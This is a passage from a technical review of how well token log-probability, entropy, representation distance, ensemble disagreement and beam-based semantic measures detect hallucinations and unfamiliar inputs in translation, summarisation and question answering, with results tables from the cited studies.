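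In the image captions, the share of verbs that did not fit the picture also rose with entropy. For the most accurate of the four models, this share was 3 percent at entropies up to 0.8 and 44 percent above 4.0. Some correct words also had high entropy, such as "motorcycle" for a motorcycle covered in vines. Xiao and Wang also split the entropy into two parts, using several trained copies of each model as Malinin and Gales did. The part that reflects disagreement between the copies correlated better with hallucination in all four models, but only weakly, at 0.27 to 0.36.

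For translation, the most detailed evidence comes from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained a fairly small German-to-English model and had it translate 1.3 million clean sentences that it had not seen in training. Hallucinations are rare in such text, so they used a range of detectors to pick out suspicious translations, and professional translators labelled 3,415 of them. Of these, 2,048 were correct, 1,073 had less severe errors, and 294 were hallucinations of three kinds:

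- Fully detached hallucinations have nothing to do with the source. For a sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view, the model wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- Strongly detached hallucinations keep some of the content. A complaint about expensive bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.
- Oscillatory hallucinations repeat words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

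The beam score, which is the length-normalised log-probability, was the best hallucination detector that needed no reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, a trained metric that compares the output with a human translation. COMET's reference-free version found fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET did.

In a follow-up on the same data, Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the log-probability separately for each kind. The last column shows what share of the other translations a system would also flag if it set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the hallucinations:

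| Kind | Number | AUROC | Other translations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | 0.96 | 5% |
| Strongly detached | 90 | 0.80 | 65% |
| Oscillatory | 86 | 0.71 | 73% |
| All | 294 | 0.83 | 59% |

The log-probability is very good at finding the most severe hallucinations but poor at finding oscillation and strongly detached hallucinations. It may miss oscillation because repeated tokens are easy to predict, which raises the beam score. However, a reader can spot oscillation without knowing German, and a simple count of repeated phrases caught 32 of the 86 cases with no false alarms. Strongly detached hallucinations are more worrying because they can look like normal sentences, such as one about a hotel in Stockholm.

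The translators reviewed only translations that looked suspicious by at least one measure, so false alarms would be less common in ordinary text. The data also leave out the most confident errors, hallucinations that scored well on every detector, so the log-probability probably misses more hallucinations than the table implies.

Guerreiro and colleagues set the threshold to flag the 0.4 percent of translations with the lowest scores. They obtained very similar thresholds from only 10,000 sentences, and they recommend using clean text from the domain where the system will be used. The hospital experiments used the same percentile rule but refused a much larger share of inputs. In both cases, the threshold depends on a guess about how common failures are.

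The researchers then tested retrying flagged translations instead of refusing. For each of 200 flagged translations, they generated ten alternatives by randomly switching off parts of the network, and used a quality model to pick the best one. Of the original translations, 33 percent were already correct, and retrying raised the share to 85 percent. The model could therefore translate most of the remaining inputs correctly, whereas retrying would not help with an unanswerable question.

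Other signals can detect hallucinations better than the log-probability. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much each output depended on the source sentence. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of the fully detached hallucinations, 67 percent of the flagged translations were fully detached, compared with 31 percent for the log-probability. For hallucinations of all kinds, this measure did no better than the log-probability, but a separate model that compares the meaning of the source and the translation raised the share of flagged translations that were hallucinations from 14 to 26 percent.

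### Log-probability and entropy in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies look for individual wrong words, which is harder than finding a translation that has gone completely wrong. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, tested three models on 12 language pairs. They report average precision, the precision averaged over all thresholds, for which random guessing scores the share of words that are wrong:

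| Signal | mBART-50, encyclopedia text | Aya23-35B, mixed text | NLLB, social media and biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Token log-probability | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Token entropy | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Best trained detector | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Entropy and log-probability both detect errors better than guessing in every case, and the best detector trained on human error labels beats both. Entropy does at least as well as log-probability here, whereas Malinin and Gales found log-probability clearly better for ranking whole translations. Professional editors also disagree about what counts as an error. When Sarti and colleagues scored them against each other on the third dataset, the average score was only 0.28.

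*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar result for the 2024 models Aya23 and Llama3-70B. Log-probability and entropy detected wrong tokens with average F1 scores of 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for guessing. The confidence that the models stated in words or numbers scored 0.10 to 0.17. This stated confidence hardly correlated with log-probability and entropy, so combining the two kinds of signal might find more errors than using either alone.

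Entropy was the best calibrated of the methods in the study, with an average gap of 5 to 6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. However, good calibration does not guarantee that a signal can detect errors. If 95 percent of the tokens are right, a constant confidence of 95 percent is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which tokens are wrong.

Some researchers try to make the translation model's scores reflect translation quality. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, sampled 16 translations for each of about 2,000 sentences and scored them with a trained quality model. They then fine-tuned the translation model so that its log-probabilities correlated with these scores. After fine-tuning, the average log-probability agreed with expert judgements better than some dedicated quality models did, and the translations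 improved. The translation model probably also learns the quality model's mistakes, since the quality model's scores are the training target.

A good translation can get a low score when several wordings are possible. Dinh and Niehues (2025) address this problem in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* by adding the probabilities of such words together. If "begin" has a probability of 0.45 and "start" 0.40, whichever word the model selects gets a score of 0.85. Across several tasks and models, this raised the score's correlation with output quality by 0.208 on average. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) addresses the same problem with an additional output layer that can give several words a high score at once.

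This correction could make unanswerable questions harder to detect. If a model divides its probability between the admission date and the discharge date because the database has no column for appointments, adding the two probabilities produces a score near certainty and hides the uncertainty that could have flagged the question. Adding probabilities makes sense only when all the leading candidates are acceptable, which is often true of synonyms in a translation but not of column names in a query.

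## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in summarisation and translation

A threshold on entropy or the beam score can detect unfamiliar text only if such text makes the model less certain. If a user sends a chat transcript to a news summariser, for example, the input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source or follows a different pattern than the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether uncertainty rises on such inputs.

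For summarisation, they fine-tuned PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model, on BBC articles with short summaries, then tested it on articles from other publishers, Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat dialogues. For translation, they trained a model on English-French data from a 2015 translation competition and tested it on legal, medical and software texts, film subtitles, the Koran and Reddit comments, among others.

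Their baseline signal was perplexity, which is the beam score s(y) on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity}(y) = e^{-s(y)}$$

A beam score of −0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally probable tokens at every position. Higher perplexity means lower confidence. In summarisation, the AUROC for using perplexity to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones was 0.851 for chat dialogues but only 0.424 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A value below 0.5 means that the model was usually more confident about these articles than about the BBC articles it was trained to summarise. In translation, the AUROC was 0.343 for software texts and 0.359 for subtitles.

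Perplexity measures how predictable the output is, which depends on more than how familiar the input is. Formulaic text can be easy to predict even if the model has seen little of its kind. Ren and colleagues also describe a common failure in which the model summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", including one about a man who had jumped into a creek to escape the police.

### Measuring distance from the training data

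Ren and colleagues instead compare the model's internal representation of a text with those of its training texts:

1. Run the encoder on a sample of training inputs. For each input, average the final-layer vectors of all its tokens into a single vector z.
2. Fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to these vectors by computing their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of a new input from this Gaussian.
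4. Fit a second Gaussian to a broad sample of web text, and compute the distance from that as well.
5. Subtract the second distance from the first to get the relative Mahalanobis distance.

In symbols, with the subscript 0 for the background text:

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu), \qquad \text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

The covariance matrix scales each direction by how much the training texts vary in it. The formula gives a squared distance, so a text three standard deviations from the mean in one direction scores 9.

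A made-up example with two coordinates shows the effect of subtracting the background distance. All means are zero. The training texts have a standard deviation of 1 along both coordinates, while the web texts have 3 along the first and 1 along the second. Text P lies at (3, 0) and text Q at (0, 3), so both have a Mahalanobis distance of 9 from the training data. P is typical of the web texts, with a background distance of 1, so its relative distance is 8. Q is as unusual for the web as for the training data, so its background distance is also 9 and its relative distance is 0. Only P looks more like background text than training text.

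The same procedure works on outputs, using the decoder's vectors. Ren and colleagues fitted the first Gaussian to human-written summaries or translations and the background Gaussian to the model's own outputs for background text, which therefore needs no reference outputs. The model's outputs on unfamiliar text have typical defects, which increase the contrast between the two Gaussians. The model already computes these vectors during generation, so the method adds very little computation.

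The output distances worked better for summarisation. The first three columns of figures are AUROC values, and the last is the mean human rating of 100 summaries on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Text to summarise | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (familiar) | – | – | – | 3.5 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 3.1 |
| Other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 | – |
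| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 | – |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 2.3 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 1.9 |

For translation the input distances were slightly better. Quality here is BLEURT, an automatic score on which higher is better:

| Text to translate | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out familiar text | – | – | – | 0.674 |
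| Legal | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Software | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.491 |

Relative distance detects unfamiliar text far better than perplexity everywhere except on legal text.

### Unfamiliar text that the model handles well

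The legal texts come from a different source than the training data, but the model translated them better than any other set. The training data contains 48.8 percent of their distinct words, compared with 45.4 percent for the held-out familiar text. An AUROC of 0.389 on the legal texts is a failure if the aim is to recognise the source, but a system meant to refuse bad translations does not need to flag them.

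Relative distance separates the CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles almost perfectly, yet people rated their summaries only 0.4 points lower. A system that refused every unfamiliar input would throw away many usable summaries.

Inputs with familiar wording can also get bad answers. The question about a patient's next appointment resembles many answerable questions about hospital visits, so its vector may lie close to the training data even though no correct query exists. This could be one reason a distance rule performed so unevenly on TrustSQL.

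Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic classifier to separate the training vectors from the background vectors. Using input vectors, it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 0.828 for relative distance. But it gave near and distant sources similar scores and was much worse at predicting summary quality, so it was a worse basis for refusals than relative distance.

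### Combining distance with perplexity

Ren and colleagues decide which outputs to release by ranking all inputs by perplexity and by relative distance, converting both ranks to percentiles, and adding them. The system refuses the inputs with the highest sums. An article at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance has a sum of 125, so the system refuses it before one at the 80th and 20th percentiles, whose sum is 100. Ranking by perplexity alone would reverse the order. A live system would need a stored set of reference scores to compute the percentiles, as ProbGate would for its ranks.

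They measured how well each score predicts human ratings with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of summaries. A τ of 1 means that every pair is in the right order, and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.256 means that about 63 percent of pairs are in the right order.

| Summaries | Perplexity | Relative distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 0.256 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
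| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit stories | 0.081 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.068 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| All four together | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.415 |

Perplexity predicts quality best on familiar articles and hardly at all on chat dialogues, where distance is the better predictor. With 100 summaries per source, each τ has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the smaller differences between rows could be chance. A linear regression on perplexity and both relative distances, trained on a tenth of the data with automatic quality scores, reached a τ of 0.422 on all four sources, about the same as adding percentiles.

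The gain from adding distance depends on the mix of inputs. Three quarters of the rated summaries were of unfamiliar text, and there was no gain on BBC articles alone.

In translation, adding input distance raised τ from 0.286 to 0.361 across all sources together, but lowered it from 0.225 to 0.154 within the software texts and from 0.222 to 0.161 within the Koran. Distance helped mainly by separating badly translated sources from well translated ones. It was a poor guide to which sentences within a single source the model would get wrong. Used alone, it beat perplexity only when the system refused more than about 65 percent of all sentences.

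The combined score caught some obvious failures. For two of the three CNN and Daily Mail articles it ranked as most doubtful, the summary was the copyright notice.

### Disagreement between models

Malinin and Gales look for unfamiliar inputs in another way, through the disagreement between their separately trained models, which should be small where the training data settle the answer. For one token and M models with distributions p₁ to p_M, whose average is p̄, the total uncertainty divides as follows:

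$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Suppose two models choose between two candidates for the next token. These are three made-up cases, with entropies in nats:

| Case | First candidate, models 1 and 2 | Total | Shared | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
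| Two good synonyms | 0.60 and 0.55 | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.001 |
| Unfamiliar word | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.688 | 0.556 | 0.133 |
| Copied foreign word | 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.213 | 0.191 | 0.022 |

Total uncertainty hardly distinguishes the synonyms from the unfamiliar word, but disagreement does. The copied word has by far the lowest total uncertainty, so an entropy threshold would accept it first. Its disagreement is small, but still many times higher than for the synonyms.

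To score whole outputs, Malinin and Gales average these quantities over the tokens and then over the five outputs in the beam. They also propose a variant called reverse mutual information. It compares the log-probability of each beam output under the averaged prediction with its mean log-probability under the individual models. With ten models per language pair and ordinary news sentences as the familiar text, the AUROC values were:

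| Unfamiliar input | Mean token entropy | Log-probability | Disagreement | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken English, into German | 0.660 | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| English with shuffled tokens, into German | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| French, given to the English-German models | 0.271 | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 |
| German, given to the English-German models | 0.408 | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.892 |
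| German, given to the English-French models | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.389 | 0.678 |

The first two columns measure total uncertainty and are much worse than guessing on foreign text. The models copied the French or German words into the output with high confidence, so the least suitable inputs got the lowest uncertainty scores. Ott and colleagues saw the same copying in models trained on faulty sentence pairs. The measures of disagreement do better, but they also score below 0.5 for German text in the English-French system. Malinin and Gales suggest that copying is so strong for an unfamiliar language that it affects even these measures.

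Speech recognition does not have this problem, because a model cannot copy sound into text. Total uncertainty and disagreement both scored about 0.95 or more on meeting recordings and almost 1 on French speech. Entropy therefore fails on unfamiliar input only in some tasks, so a designer has to test for it.

Disagreement is not a general replacement for the beam score. Log-probability was much better at finding poor translations of ordinary English-German news, with a prediction rejection ratio of 45.8, compared with 27.3 for disagreement and 28.9 for reverse mutual information. Ren and colleagues similarly found that perplexity worked best on familiar text and distance on unfamiliar text.

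The method requires training ten large models separately and running all of them for every token, which takes about ten times the computation of running a single model. Using ten models also improves the translations, raising the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.1 for English to German. Malinin and Gales estimate that four to six models would provide most of this improvement, but they did not report how detection changes with fewer models.

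Ren and colleagues tried a substitute that needs less computation, running one summarisation model ten times with random parts of the network switched off. It reached an AUROC of 0.956 on chat dialogues but only 0.497 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They averaged the perplexities of the ten runs, which measures total uncertainty, so the result shows little about disagreement. Neither study compared disagreement with relative distance on the same inputs.

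### Tests on newer language models

Distance measures look much worse in later tests on general language models. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven summarisation and question-answering datasets. When each text was represented by one averaged vector, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance usually had prediction rejection ratios near or below zero, which is no better than refusing at random.

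Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 measures on four tasks with three older models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2). Both distances were among the five worst measures in 10 of the 12 task-model combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because a hallucinated answer still comes from the same model, so its representation need not be unusual.

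These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Both newer studies fitted the distances to examples of the same task and used them to identify wrong answers, so most test inputs were familiar. Ren and colleagues had also found almost no relation between distance and quality on BBC articles. The newer studies are good evidence against using distance alone to find errors, but they do not test whether it can recognise text from another source.

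Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results by measuring the distance of each token from the tokens of good answers, at every layer of the model. A linear regression then combines these distances with the probability of the whole output. This adds only 5 to 8 percent to the running time, but it needs training answers with quality scores. The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Llama, where 1 is perfect:

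| Test data | Output probability alone | Regression trained on the same dataset | Regression trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| Medical questions | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Science questions | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| Multiple-choice exams | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

On two of the five datasets, the regression trained on other data does worse than the output probability alone. A detector designed for unfamiliar text can therefore perform worse when the text differs from its own training data. Another version, which uses a separate rule to combine the distance score and output probability, did better, scoring 0.283 on the misconceptions and 0.770 on the exams.

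For ensembles, the newer evidence mostly supports Malinin and Gales. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that language models disagree more on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. Disagreement shrinks as models grow, by about 24 to 37 percent for each tenfold increase in size according to the paper's fitted curves for public models. A threshold chosen for one model size would therefore flag too few inputs with a larger one.

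Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also stress that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. These shared errors shrink faster than disagreement as models get larger, so disagreement reveals a larger share of the errors in an ensemble of large models. But the models have to be trained separately from the start, because models that share most of their training and branch late disagree much less. If a hospital fine-tuned T5 ten times from the same pretrained weights, the ten models would probably share more confident errors than ten models trained independently.

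Using existing models requires no extra training, and the models don't share a common starting point. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the meanings of answers from several open-weight models of similar size. If two models confidently give different wrong answers, comparing them reveals a problem that repeated sampling from either one would miss. Across ten tasks, adding this comparison to a measure of each model's own consistency improved error detection and abstention.

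*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reduces the computation needed by using small draft models to estimate a large model's uncertainty. This approach assumes that the draft models agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones. The German sentences in the English-French system are a counterexample, because all ten models agreed after learning to copy the input.

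## Comparing several beam outputs in question answering

Malinin and Gales trained ten models to measure disagreement, but beam search also produces several alternative outputs from a single model. The hospital systems of Lee and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues ran five beams per question, but their signals used only the selected query.

The other beams can explain why the selected output has a low score. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda et al., 2025) lists ten beams from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, for the question "what currency does cyprus use?" The top beam, "Euro", has a probability of only 0.439. "euro" has another 0.201, and "Euros", "EURO" and "euros" add 0.028. The total probability of this answer is therefore at least 0.67, and much of the apparent doubt is about spelling. For another question, the top beam is "cancer" at 0.228 and the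 next is "tuberculosis" at 0.150. These answers conflict, so the low score reflects doubt about the answer itself.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over meanings instead of wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, compute it in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question at random from the model.
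2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy over the three outputs is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. If the second output were "Rome", there would be nothing to group and the entropy would stay at 0.94 nats.

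Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and models. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The grouping sometimes fails, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and flagged a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. A model that learned a falsehood in training may repeat it every time.

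### Weighting beams by their probability

Random sampling often returns the same short answer several times. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten samples for each of 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. For answers of two to four tokens, 30 to 50 percent of the samples repeated an earlier one, compared with about 17 percent for answers of eight tokens or more. How often an answer repeats gives an estimate of its probability, but a system with access to the token probabilities can calculate that probability directly.

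Fadeeva and colleagues therefore replace the samples with the M outputs of a beam search, b₁ to b_M, and weight each one by its probability:

$$w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(b_j \mid x)}, \qquad U = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\bigl(1 - s(b_i, y_*)\bigr)$$

Here y\* is the answer the system returns, and s is its similarity to a beam, from 0 to 1. This similarity is a language model's estimate of the probability that one answer implies the other. U is the resulting dissimilarity, which is high when probable alternatives conflict with the returned answer.

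The calculation for three of the Cyprus beams is short if similarity is simply 1 for the same currency and 0 otherwise:

| Beam | Probability | Weight | Adds to U if the answer is "Euro" | Adds to U if the answer is "Cyprus pound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 0.439 | 0.601 | 0 | 0.601 |
| euro | 0.201 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Cyprus pound | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Total | 0.731 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

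Fadeeva and colleagues give the model's greedy answer as "Cyprus pound", the currency that the euro replaced in 2008. Its dissimilarity over all ten beams is 0.80. Greedy decoding could not have chosen this answer from these probabilities, because "Euro" begins with a more probable token. The example may combine outputs from different runs, but the arithmetic still illustrates the method.

Semantic entropy describes the question rather than a particular answer, so it is 0.38 nats for the three beams whether the system returns the euro or the outdated pound. This is probably one reason it did worse than dissimilarity in the experiments. With beams from the base version of Gemma, its prediction rejection ratio was 0.472, compared with 0.650 for dissimilarity.

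### How much probability the beams must cover

Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 leaves out every output that the beam search did not return. Let m be the combined probability of the beams, and let μ_B and μ_O be the average dissimilarity inside and outside the beam. The true average is mμ_B + (1 − m)μ_O, while the beam estimate is μ_B. Random sampling has no such bias, but its typical error is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity. Beams are therefore more accurate than the same number of samples when

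$$(1-m)\,\lvert \mu_B - \mu_O \rvert < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

Fadeeva and colleagues replace the difference on the left with its maximum, 1, and σ with its maximum, 1/2. This gives m > 1 − 1/(2√M), or about 0.84 for ten beams. With the base version of Gemma, 22.7 percent of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions met this condition, as did 30 to 40 percent of those with answers of at most three tokens.

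They call the condition sufficient, but it does not guarantee that beams are better, because a guarantee needs the smallest possible σ, not the largest. Suppose ten beams hold 0.85 of the probability and all agree with the answer, while everything outside them conflicts with it. The true dissimilarity is 0.15 and the beam estimate is 0, an error of 0.15. σ is √(0.85 × 0.15), or 0.357, so ten random samples have a typical error of only 0.113.

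Because σ is at least √(m(1 − m)) times the difference between μ_B and μ_O, beams are guaranteed to be more accurate when m > M/(M + 1). For ten beams this threshold is about 0.91, which at most 22.7 percent of the questions can meet. Beams can still be more accurate at much lower coverage if the outputs outside them resemble those inside. Neither condition indicates whether the answer is right.

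When the beams cover little of the total probability, a wrong answer can look reliable. Asked who plays Charlie in the *Santa Clause* films, the model answered "Tim Allen", who plays Charlie's father. The ten beams have a combined probability of only 0.40. Three versions of "Tim Allen" account for 0.33, and the right answer, Eric Lloyd, is the tenth beam, at 0.004. Rescaling the beam probabilities to sum to 1 gives "Tim Allen" 83 percent of the weight. The published dissimilarity is 0.31 with beams and 0.43 with random samples, so the beams made this error harder to catch.

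A designer could record the combined probability before rescaling and treat a low value as a warning. Fadeeva and colleagues tried a related remedy that assigns the leftover probability to random samples from outside the beam. This method did best in some tests but not consistently.

### Results by model

The main experiments use six question-answering datasets. TriviaQA and WebQuestions test knowledge stored in the model, CoQA and HotpotQA supply a text, and CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple choice. The table gives prediction rejection ratios averaged over all six, with ten samples or ten beams per question. The last column gives results for the beam dissimilarity multiplied by the negative log-probability of the answer.

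| Model | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Dissimilarity, samples | Dissimilarity, beams | Beams and log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.422 | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.344 | 0.364 | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.426 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.292 | 0.317 | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.345 |
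| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.407 | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.473 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.289 | 0.297 | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.347 |

Beam dissimilarity beats sequence probability and mean token entropy on all six models except the instruction-tuned version of Gemma. On that model, using beams instead of samples lowered the ratio from 0.549 to 0.413 on TriviaQA and from 0.415 to 0.321 on WebQuestions, although it raised the other four. Beam dissimilarity combined with log-probability beats both basic signals on every model, so it seems the safer choice for an untested model.

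For the base models, most of the improvement comes from comparing several answers rather than from using beams. With Gemma, moving from sequence probability to sampled dissimilarity adds 0.159, and replacing the samples with beams adds another 0.020. With Qwen, the beams add 0.001. In tests on TriviaQA and CoQA, the advantage of beams became negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more, where random samples seldom repeat. Beams may therefore help little with SQL, since even a short query is longer than that.

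Weighting by probability beat equal weights in three of four tests with two base models. The exception was TriviaQA with Llama, where equal weights scored 0.668 and probability weights scored 0.623.

Beam search returns the same outputs every time, which removes the variation between runs that random sampling causes. Fadeeva and colleagues support their claim of lower variance with the theoretical argument above, but do not report how much the scores vary over repeated runs. A stable score can still be consistently wrong, as with "Tim Allen".

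They describe the extra computation as essentially zero when a system already uses beam search, but they report no running times. For their main results, they score the greedy answer, so generating the ten beams requires extra computation. When they scored the top beam instead, dissimilarity still beat both basic signals on all six models. For the base version of Gemma, it reached 0.466, compared with 0.400 for sequence probability and 0.317 for mean token entropy. A system also has to run the similarity model once for each beam. Grouping ten answers for semantic entropy takes up to 45 pairwise comparisons. Five beams were enough on TriviaQA, and two on ARC-Challenge.

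### A score from probabilities alone

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, leave out the comparison of meanings. Their score, PRO, uses only the probabilities of the K most probable outputs, p₁ to p_K in descending order:

$$\text{PRO} = -\ln p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

Every output outside the top K has a probability of at most p_K, so its negative log-probability is at least −ln p_K. Using this minimum for all of these outputs gives a lower bound on the entropy over whole outputs. The method keeps only outputs whose probability reaches a cut-off α, so K varies by question. With K = 1, the score is the negative log-probability of the top output.

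The three Cyprus beams give a PRO of 1.55 nats, compared with 0.82 for "Euro" alone. The score would be the same if the second beam were "dollar" instead of "euro", so PRO cannot distinguish uncertainty about spelling from uncertainty about the currency.

PRO still detected wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.739 over three datasets and five models, compared with 0.715 for the top output's log-probability and 0.618 for semantic entropy. About two thirds of the gain over log-probability came from one model, Llama2-13B. Nguyen and colleagues also chose α separately for each model and dataset, using about 100 validation questions. The best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90.

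The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage because Nguyen and colleagues computed it from diverse beam search, which favors differences between groups of beams, whereas Kuhn and colleagues estimate it from random samples.

Repeated outputs also distort PRO. In one published example, "John Quincy Adams" appears three times with a probability of 0.455 each, and the ten probabilities add up to 1.74. The printed score of 0.40 counts all three copies, and counting the answer once raises it to 1.36. For a wrong answer about a film role, the printed score is 2.14, or 2.21 without repeats. The wrong answer still looks less certain, but the gap between the two scores is only about half as large without repeats.

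No experiment compares PRO with beam dissimilarity on the same outputs. On TriviaQA, beam dissimilarity had an AUROC of 0.923 with the base version of Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.863 for sequence probability. PRO's average gain over the top output on that dataset was 0.032, with five older models. These results are only weak evidence that comparing meanings is worth the extra step, because the models were different.

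### Agreement when no answer is correct

Fadeeva et al. and Nguyen et al. tested whether their scores detect wrong answers to answerable questions. Neither study tested unanswerable questions, so it remains unknown whether beam outputs conflict more when no correct answer exists.

The closest evidence comes from semantic entropy with random samples. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old. Semantic entropy detected wrong TriviaQA answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, but its AUROC was only 0.60 for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?" Counting hedging words such as "perhaps" in the chat model's answers reached 0.75.

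Goloburda and colleagues found a similar drop with newer models. When they mixed underspecified questions into the test, the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.444, about the same as for sequence probability and mean token entropy. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so comparing their answers revealed little.

Agreement among answers is also weak evidence that they are right. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports figures implying that when all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers to a TriviaQA question had the same meaning, they were wrong about a quarter of the time. On questions about common misconceptions, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026).

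For the question about a patient's next appointment, the five beams might use different date columns and return conflicting dates, which would be a useful warning. But they could also be five versions of the same wrong query, which could easily happen with the venous catheter question. The hospital systems already generate these beams, and running all five queries would show whether their results agree.

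## Confident answers to questions with missing information

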